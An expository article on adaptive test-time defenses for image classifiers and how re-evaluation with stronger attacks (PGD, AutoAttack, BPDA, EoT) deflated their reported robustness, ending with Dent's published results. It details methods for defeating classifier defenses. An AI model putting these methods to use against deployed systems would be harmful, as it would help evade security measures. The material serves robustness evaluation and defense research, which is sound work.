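# Adversarial defenses that adapt their weights or inputs at test time, and what re-evaluation found

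## How robustness to adversarial examples is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker shifts the colours of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Most defenses are static, meaning that engineers train the model to withstand such changes and then keep its weights and its handling of inputs fixed. An adaptive test-time defense (adaptive defense for short) runs an optimization or some other iterative computation on each image or batch of images before predicting. It either changes the image to try to undo an attack (input purification) or changes the model's own weights, normalization statistics or activations (model adaptation). The static model underneath is called the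 base model.

In 2020 and 2021, several research groups reported that adaptive defenses made image classifiers much more robust. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and concluded that none was significantly better than static ones. Both sides define robustness the same way and mostly used the same dataset and limits on the attacker, but they got different numbers because they ran different attacks. Understanding the dispute therefore requires some knowledge of how attacks work and how they fail.

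### Images, perturbations and budgets

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, and researchers scale them to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier $f$ turns those numbers into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct class and $\delta$ for the change, or perturbation. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

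$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The prediction is wrong, the change stays within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the result is still a valid image.

Researchers commonly measure the size of the change in two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the field's standard leaderboard, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

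Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 (sometimes written as 0.031 or simply 8) lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in the image this much at once. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is instead shared across all the values, so the attacker can shift every value by about 2.3 levels or change a single value by half its range.

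Researchers set these budgets by convention, keeping them small enough that the correct label should not change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Ordinary training tries to make a model's average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. To measure robustness, researchers let the attacker move first:

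$$\text{adversarial risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial risk is the average, over all images, of the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this is the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

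Adversarial training chooses the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize this quantity, which is itself a maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this work in practice with a simple loop. For each batch of training images, they ran an attack on the current model to approximate the inner maximum, then took a normal training step on the attacked images. By Danskin's theorem, this moves the weights in a direction that reduces the adversarial loss if the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the procedure still lowered the adversarial loss steadily. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard, the best entries were still variants of this procedure. Adaptive defenses are usually compared against such models.

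### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

Computing the inner maximum exactly, which means finding the worst perturbation, is intractable for networks of useful size. An evaluator instead runs an attack, which finds a perturbation whose loss may be lower than the maximum. If the attack fails on an image, the image counts as robust, even if a better attack would have succeeded. Any one attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is loose if the attack is poor.

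Mądry and colleagues reported results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a range of attacks, all with the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8. The network is the same in every row:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an independently trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| One gradient step on the network itself | 56.1% |
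| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the attack in the second row would conclude that the network was almost immune. Even the figure in the last row is an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a robustness claim, so a defender has to show that no attack works. They also recommend running many attacks and keeping the best one for each image, since two attacks with the same average may succeed on different images. Nobody knows a model's true robustness, so the practical reference point is the best attack so far. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) scores an attack by how close it comes to the lowest robustness found by a pool of attacks.

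### Projected gradient descent

PGD, projected gradient descent, is the standard attack. (Despite the name, it climbs: the attacker wants the loss to go up.) Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, can also compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the 3,072 input values. PGD uses that information over and over:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

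1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. In the $\ell_\infty$ version only the sign counts.
4. Project (the $\Pi$ in the formula): pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range.
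5. Repeat from step 2.

Here is one update for three colour values, using invented gradients. The values range from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 125 | +0.40 | 127 | 127 |
| 120 | 127 | +0.003 | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.02 | −1 | 0 |

The first value changes without restriction. The second goes above 128, the maximum its budget allows, so the projection brings it back to 128. The third, at −1, is still within its budget, but colour values in an image cannot be negative.

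The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. Its results are in the one-step row of the table of accuracies. It is weaker because it relies on the gradient at the original image for the full step to the edge of the budget.

### APGD and AutoAttack

An evaluator can get PGD's settings wrong, especially the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations. APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and adds some momentum from the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised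 the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

The gain from this alone is modest. Averaged over 43 models, APGD brought robust accuracy to 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best ordinary PGD variant with the same loss. A change of loss made more difference. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Take a model with scores of 10, 6 and 2 for three classes, the first being correct. Its probability for the correct class is about 98%, and the gradient is small but usable. Now multiply all scores by 1,000. Every prediction stays the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has nothing to follow.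 Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio of score differences (the difference of logits ratio, or DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}},$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example it equals −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. With this loss APGD's average fell to 48.53%. The most extreme model in their tests kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, and 0.00% under APGD with a targeted form of DLR that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class.

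AutoAttack bundles four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune anything:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square, which uses no gradients at all.

Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and one success is enough to count an image as broken. On 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for a new defense and say that it is not the ultimate attack. They designed it for models that stay fixed. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, unperturbed image,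 which causes problems later on.

### Attacks that use less information

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model and tests it on another. For an adaptive defense, the obvious source is the base model, which is fast and easy to differentiate. The attack is weak when the two models are poorly matched, as the 86.0% row in the table of accuracies shows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer well between robust models but poorly from robust models to ordinary ones.

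Score-based attacks use only the scores a model returns for the images sent to it, without access to its internals. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches by trial and error. Its $\ell_\infty$ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changed by the full perturbation budget in a random direction. It then repeatedly picks a random square patch, sets the change in each colour channel to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and queries the model again. It keeps the new patch if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search continues. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries per image.

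Decision-based attacks use even less information, only the predicted label. RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the direction in which the label flips after the shortest distance. On several defenses with claimed state-of-the-art robustness, it still gave a robust accuracy up to 28% lower than PGD did.

A result like that is a warning sign, because an attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with label access can. If the better-informed attack performs worse, its gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list further symptoms: a single gradient step beats many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size sometimes fails. RobustBench issues a warning when Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This check was added after AutoAttack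 lowered one model's robust accuracy from a published 52.4% to 18.50%, mostly through Square. Rerunning Square from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.40%.

### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EoT

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that leave an attacker without a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. They examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training was one of the two approaches that held up. Gradients can be missing or wrong because some step is not differentiable, they can be random because the defense is, or they can vanish or explode because the computation is very deep. Adaptive defenses could easily have the third problem, since backpropagating through a defense that takes 40 optimization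 steps before predicting is like backpropagating through a very deep network.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first form. This defense replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the value to 0.67 leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this by running the real defense to compute the prediction and replacing the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. A model with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy in the defense's original evaluation but 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without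 the encoding.

For input purification there is an even simpler stand-in. If a purifier $g$ returns something close to its input, then $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that its derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}.$$

The attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues caution that this shortcut gets weaker when the purifier runs for many iterations.

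Expectation over transformation (EoT) handles randomness in a defense by averaging gradients over random draws. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial examples that survive changes of angle and viewpoint. Suppose a defense randomly resizes the image before classifying it, and five random draws give gradients of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +1 for some colour value. An attacker who uses one draw has a two-in-five chance of moving the value the wrong way. The average is +0.6, so an attacker who uses all five moves it up. One of the nine defenses in the 2018 study resized and padded images at random, and its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over many more random draws as computationally impossible. EoT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

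The averaging takes a lot of computation. A 100-step attack with 20 draws per step needs 2,000 gradients per image, and with an adaptive defense each gradient may involve a whole optimization. Averaging also doesn't solve every problem. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) observes that a better gradient at one point gives no information about the loss at neighbouring points. Attacks on some defenses need both BPDA and EoT. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defense that masks pixels at random and then reconstructs the image. Its designers had used BPDA without averaging over the masks. Under an attack that combined BPDA with EoT, the defense was less robust than the same network with adversarial training alone.

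### What the attacker knows

Robustness claims normally assume a white-box attacker, one with full access. In the version that Croce, Gowal and colleagues use, the attacker knows how the defense optimizes at test time and has the parameters of the classifier and any auxiliary network. The attacker does not know the state of the random number generator, so they can average over the defense's random draws but cannot predict them. If the defense works on batches, the attacker may control one image in the batch or all of them.

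The computing time an attack needs does not count toward a defense's robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. This principle is harder to apply to adaptive defenses than to most others, because anything that slows their predictions also slows every attack on them, and an evaluator with limited computing time may stop too early.

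The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. An "adaptive attack" usually means an attack that someone designs after seeing the complete defense and with knowledge of how it works, while an adaptive defense adjusts itself to each input. Below, "adaptive" describes only defenses, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called "defense-aware".

### Why RobustBench excludes adaptive defenses

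RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or by a lower figure if someone else has found one. In the 2021 edition, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 66.56% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The leaderboard accepts only models with generally nonzero gradients, deterministic predictions and no optimization loop in the forward pass. The last condition excludes nearly every adaptive defense.

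Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a practical reason for the rule. Backpropagating through an optimization loop is very difficult or requires an extreme amount of computation, and evaluators of such defenses usually have to design special losses by hand. No standard attack works reliably across all of them, so a ranking based on AutoAttack could drastically overstate their robustness. The rule also reflects experience, since defenses that break its conditions have often made gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. The researchers accept that the rule may bias the leaderboard, promise to lift it once a reliable standard test exists, and name test-time adaptation as a candidate for a future benchmark. Until then, a robustness figure for an adaptive defense depends on the attack its evaluators chose to build, and the first evaluators are the people who proposed the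 defense.

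## Why researchers expected adaptation to help, 2018 to 2021

Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, already ran an iterative computation on every test image. Both designs were based on a guess about why adversarial examples work. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples may look ordinary to a person but are kinds of images that rarely occur in the training data, so the classifier never learned to handle them. If so, a defender can repair an adversarial image by making it more typical of that data.

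### Moving images back toward the training data

Song and colleagues tested whether adversarial images are less probable than clean ones. They used PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates an image's probability by predicting each colour value from the ones before it. Adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images got systematically lower probabilities than clean ones. Images with random noise of the same size also got lower probabilities, but the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so low probability alone doesn't explain the errors.

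PixelDefend looks for the most probable image close to the one submitted:

$$\max_{x^*}\; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

An exact solution is intractable, so the defense goes through the image one colour value at a time and picks the most probable value under PixelCNN within the permitted range, which on CIFAR-10 was 16 levels above or below the input value. The classifier then labels the result.

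With an attack budget of 8, PixelDefend raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. The best combination of PixelDefend and adversarial training reached 70%, against 32% for the best defense without purification. These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by treating all the purification steps as one very deep network, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged, after taking about ten hours per hundred images. The researchers took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find, and released their code so that others could try.

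*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short random vector $z$ into an image. For each test image $x$, the defense runs gradient descent on $z$ to reduce $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$, typically for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and gives the classifier the best reconstruction instead of $x$. More steps help only up to a point, because a very faithful reconstruction also reproduces the perturbation. On handwritten digits, accuracy under a transfer attack rose from 80% at 25 steps to 93% at 400 and then fell to 91% at 1,600.

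Under a strong white-box attack, one digit classifier's accuracy was 14.1% without Defense-GAN and 98.9% with it. Samangouei and colleagues thought Defense-GAN's optimization loop was part of the protection, since an attacker would have to differentiate through all of its steps.

Athalye and colleagues found ways around both loops. Against PixelDefend they used BPDA, which cut the ordinary network's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Against Defense-GAN they searched over $z$ instead of over pixels:

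$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ gets smaller as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. This finds images that the generator can produce exactly, that lie close to the original and that the classifier gets wrong. The search succeeded every time and took less than a minute per image. The changes were about 1.46 times as large, on average, as those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

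Adversarial examples exist among the images that Defense-GAN's generative model can produce, which undercuts the original guess that it would not produce them. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged. The real one doesn't quite find the nearest image the generator can make, so it alters them, and an attack that relies on them fails. A BPDA attack still reduced accuracy to 55%, and some of the remaining robustness comes from the defense's imprecise search. DiffPure, a 2022 defense, used the same approach with a stronger kind of generative model.

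### Goodfellow's case for models that change

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued for adaptation on different grounds. Robust accuracy counts each test image once, but a real attacker who finds one mistake can submit the same image again and again. Suppose a classifier has an ordinary error rate $r$ and the attacker may submit $m$ images. Finding a mistake takes about $1/r$ tries, so the error rate under attack is roughly

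$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

With an error rate of 2% and 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an image the model gets wrong and can then repeat it, for a total error rate of about 99.5%. Keeping the total down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it generally doesn't reduce errors on natural images and often increases them. Randomness helps only partly, because the attacker can repeat any image that the model gets wrong more than half the time.

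Goodfellow concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that models should keep changing after deployment. His toy example was a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when one is repeated, which limits the error rate an attacker can cause by resubmitting the same mistake. He also showed that an attacker with a copy of the model can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. He hoped that later designs would change unpredictably enough to make the attacker's copy out of date, but he doubted that changing would be enough by itself.

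This argument applies poorly to the adaptive defenses that followed. Goodfellow wanted a model that changes between queries. A defense that resets for each image and uses no randomness always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker can reproduce its mistakes as easily as those of a static model.

The moving target is an older idea in computer security. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the defense Dent, cites a 2011 analysis by Evans and colleagues, who considered moving-target defenses promising in principle but cautioned that they might not be effective in practice. Wang and colleagues replied that the analysis concerned random changes, which do not depend on the input, and that a defense could do better by responding to the input.

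### Test-time training and Tent

The best evidence for adaptation came from a neighbouring problem, images that differ from the training data for natural reasons such as blur or fog. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, built a network whose early layers feed two branches. One branch classifies the image. The other predicts whether someone has rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no human labels because the computer does the rotating. They trained both branches together. At test time the method works as follows:

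1. Make a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies of the test image, and rotate them.
2. Take a gradient step on the shared layers to improve the rotation predictions, and repeat with fresh copies, for ten steps in all.
3. Classify the image with the updated layers.
4. Restore the original weights before the next image.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, which suits a stream of images with the same problem. Sun and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of simulated corruption. The standard version always beat the same two-branch network with its weights left fixed, and it lowered the error on uncorrupted images by a further 0.2 points. The table compares the online version with a domain-adaptation method that had the entire unlabelled test set available during training, at the most severe corruption level:

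| Test images | Error, online test-time training | Error, domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Defocus blur | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| Glass blur | 34.4% | 43.7% |
| Motion blur | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| Zoom blur | 17.1% | 23.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8% | 28.2% |

Gains were smaller when the shift was natural rather than simulated. On a newly collected test set made to resemble CIFAR-10, error fell from 16.7% to 15.9%.

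Sun and colleagues also worked out when a rotation task should help with classification at all. Let $l_m$ be the classification loss, $l_s$ the rotation loss and $\theta$ the shared weights. After a small step of size $\eta$ on the rotation loss,

$$l_m(\theta - \eta\nabla l_s) \approx l_m(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s\rangle .$$

A training step on the rotation task lowers the classification loss if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product is positive. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth convex losses. In their own network, which is not convex, they found a correlation of 0.93 between the inner product and the improvement across 75 corrupted test sets. The task also has to suit the image. Classification of aeroplanes in a set of video frames did not improve, apparently because black margins on many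 frames revealed the rotation and because even people often can't tell which way up an aeroplane in the sky should be. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaced rotation with image reconstruction.

Tent, published in 2021, doesn't need a second task. It minimizes the entropy of the model's own predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class. For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Tent processes images in batches and adjusts only the normalization layers, so it works on models that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. It too improved accuracy on natural corruptions.

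These results suggested a defense because an adversarial perturbation is also a small change in the input that ruins accuracy. Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind of perturbation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images, while test-time training had handled corruptions that nobody had specified in advance, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues cite the success on natural corruptions as a reason to expect adversarial robustness. But an attacker uses the model to choose the perturbation, whereas blur doesn't depend on the model. When Wang and colleagues proposed Dent, they noted that nobody yet knew how well test-time adaptation methods withstood attacks.

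### The last-move argument

Wang and colleagues also argued more generally that an adaptive defender responds after the attack arrives, so "the defense has the last move, and therefore an advantage". Game theory has a precise version of this claim.

Let the attacker choose an attack $a$, let the defender choose a model $d$, and let $L(a,d)$ be the share of images that model $d$ gets wrong under attack $a$. A static defender commits to a model and the attacker responds, so the error rate is $\min_d \max_a L(a,d)$. If the attacker has to commit first and the defender responds, it is $\max_a \min_d L(a,d)$. Moving last never hurts the defender:

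$$\max_a \min_d L(a,d) \;\leq\; \min_d \max_a L(a,d).$$

To prove it, take any attack $a'$ and any model $d'$. The smallest loss under $a'$ can't exceed the loss for the pair, and the loss for the pair can't exceed the largest loss for $d'$:

$$\min_d L(a',d) \;\leq\; L(a',d') \;\leq\; \max_a L(a,d').$$

The left end depends only on $a'$ and the right end only on $d'$. The inequality therefore still holds when $a'$ is the attack that makes the left end largest and $d'$ is the model that makes the right end smallest. (With infinitely many choices, suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima.)

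Here is an example with invented error rates for two attacks and two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20% | 60% |
| Attack B | 50% | 10% |

If a static defender picks model 1, the attacker chooses attack B and the error rate is 50%. A defender who moves last can use model 1 against attack A and model 2 against attack B. The attacker's best choice is then A, which lowers the error rate by 30 percentage points, to 20%. Randomizing achieves part of this reduction without adaptation, since a defender who randomly uses model 1 five times out of eight, and model 2 otherwise, limits the error rate to at most 35%.

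### What the argument takes for granted

The inequality is correct, but it applies to a defender who can pick the model with the lowest true error. Finding that model requires the correct labels, which the defender doesn't have at test time. So an adaptive defender can't play the game that gave 20% in the example.

The defender has to minimize an auxiliary loss instead, such as reconstruction error, rotation error or entropy, so adapting is not guaranteed to be at least as good as staying fixed. Suppose the predictions have lower entropy with model 2 under attack A and with model 1 under attack B. A defender who picks the model with lower entropy gets 60% errors under A and 50% under B. The attacker picks A, and the adaptive defense does 10 points worse than model 1 alone. This can easily happen because entropy falls as the model becomes more confident, whether or not its predicted class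 is correct. Test-time training has the same weakness. The gradients of its rotation and classification losses agreed on corrupted photographs, but an attacker can look for images on which they disagree, where a small step that lowers the rotation loss raises the classification loss.

The argument also suggests that the attacker is caught out by the response. Wang and colleagues wrote that Dent forces the attacker to use a "stale" gradient, one computed on the model as it was before its latest update. That is true of an attacker who treats each adapted model as fixed. But the defender publishes or deploys a rule $\Gamma$ that turns each input into an adapted model, and a white-box attacker can run the rule on a private copy. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, set up the game this way. In the notation used here, the attacker solves

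$$\max_a\; L\big(a, \Gamma(a)\big).$$

The defender has committed to the rule first, so the attacker chooses an input knowing how the defender will respond. A rule based on an auxiliary loss sometimes picks the wrong model, and the attacker can search for inputs on which it does. If the rule always picked the best model, knowing the rule wouldn't help the attacker, who would still get only 20% in the example.

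Finding an effective attack can be hard in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that any one adapted model is easy to fool, but the model changes whenever the attack does. They first tried attacking the current model, letting the defense adapt, attacking the new model, and keeping the best result. A stronger version looks for one set of perturbed images that fools a whole group of models the defense might produce. They used it to break an earlier defense that retrains on test inputs. If the adaptation rule is randomized, the attacker can add expectation over transformation (EoT).

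One argument for adaptation still holds. A deterministic defense that resets after each image is mathematically a fixed function from images to labels, though a slow one to compute. The defender therefore gains no advantage from acting after the attacker, but the function may belong to a richer family than an ordinary network does, and that family may contain more robust functions. Sun and colleagues made a similar point when they described test-time training as a way past the limits of fixed model capacity. Defenses that learn from many test inputs at once also have some theoretical support. Chen and colleagues proved that in one setting such learning gives nontrivial robustness where no method without it can. Their defense of this kind kept 53.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, compared with 41.06% for adversarial training alone, but it required a lot of computation.

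## Dent, which updates the model by minimizing entropy

Dent (defensive entropy minimization), which Wang, Ju and colleagues released in May 2021, was the most direct test of the last-move argument. It extends Tent, which adapts a model to blur and fog by making its predictions more confident. Dent uses the same objective against attacks, but takes more steps and can also blur the input. It works on existing classifiers without retraining. Wang and colleagues reported that Dent raised the robust accuracy of strong adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. Later that year, another group reduced the gain to a point or two with a simple attack on the base model.

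### What Dent changes

Dent's model updates take place in the batch-normalization layers, which most image classifiers of the period contain. Such a layer rescales the numbers, or activations, that pass through the network, so that each channel has a standard mean and spread. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the channel, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A static model keeps all four at their training values. Dent can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ afresh from the test images, and it adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent. These are a small fraction of the network's parameters, but every later layer depends on them.

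For each batch of 128 images, Dent does the following:

1. Start from the base model's original weights.
2. Run the batch through the model, estimating the normalization statistics from the batch itself.
3. Compute the entropy of the predictions, and its gradient with respect to the scales and shifts.
4. Take an optimizer step that lowers the entropy, and go back to step 2. Wang and colleagues used 30 rounds in their main tests on adversarially trained models.
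5. Classify the batch with the adapted model, then discard the changes.

Dent can also blur the images with a Gaussian filter and adjust the width of the blur by the same gradient descent. This matters mainly for base models without adversarial training. One such model had 95.6% accuracy on clean images and 8.8% under AutoAttack with a small budget of 1.5/255. A fixed blur alone raised accuracy under attack to 25.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 86.2%. With ten steps of adaptation and a learned blur, the model reached 45.4% under attack. Its clean accuracy was 92.5%, because the learned blur shrinks to almost nothing on clean images. Wang and colleagues found the blur unnecessary for adversarially trained models and did not use it with them.

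In the basic version, all images in a batch share one set of scales and shifts. Dent+, the stronger version, gives each image its own set and takes only six steps. It also adds a term to the objective. Write $p_{ic}$ for the probability that the model gives class $c$ for image $i$, and $S_c = \sum_i p_{ic}$ for the total over the batch. Dent+ minimizes

$$\sum_i H(p_i) \;+\; \sum_c S_c \log S_c .$$

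The first sum is the entropy of the individual predictions. The second is smallest when the batch's predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so minimizing it discourages the model from giving every image the same label. The second sum also makes the best update for one image depend on the others in its batch.

### Confidence is not correctness

With two classes, raising the leading class's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the entropy from 0.673 to 0.325 nats, whether or not that class is right. If an attacker has already pushed the wrong class's probability to 0.6, Dent therefore tends to make the model more confident in its mistake.

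A short calculation shows how strong this tendency is. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its lead, which is positive when the first class is ahead and negative when the second is. The derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

If one image has its own parameters $\phi$, as in Dent+, and the defense takes a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the entropy alone, the lead changes by approximately

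$$\Delta z \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,\Big\|\frac{\partial z}{\partial \phi}\Big\|^2 z .$$

The factor multiplying the last $z$ is never negative, so the step can only enlarge the existing lead. In this simple case, minimizing entropy therefore never corrects a wrong answer.

In practice, Dent can change the predicted class in several ways. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a step that changes several scores at once can let the second-ranked class overtake the first. New normalization statistics, parameters shared by many images, and the balance term in Dent+ can also change a prediction. But none of these adds information about which class is correct beyond what the base model has already learned.

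Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attack has to move an image across the boundary between two classes, while Dent moves the prediction away from that boundary by raising the model's confidence. If Dent does this after every step of the attack, it keeps undoing the attack's progress. This argument is plausible as long as the image is still on the correct side of the boundary. Once the image has crossed, Dent raises the model's confidence in the wrong class, which helps the attacker.

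### The reported gains and their cost

Wang and colleagues added Dent to published adversarially trained models and ran AutoAttack on the combination. The table shows three of these models, each named after its paper's first author, under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Base model | Clean accuracy | Static, under attack | With Dent | With Dent+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.6% | 59.5% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
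| Wong | 83.3% | 43.2% | 52.3% | 71.8% |
| Ding | 88.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% | 64.4% |

With Dent+, the Carmon model's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy under attack differed by only about seven points. Against attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, Dent+ raised the accuracy of three models by 13.6 to 18.9 points. Wang and colleagues also tested Dent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using PGD with a budget of 4/255. Dent raised one model's accuracy by more than 14 points under attack and by more than 20 points on clean images.

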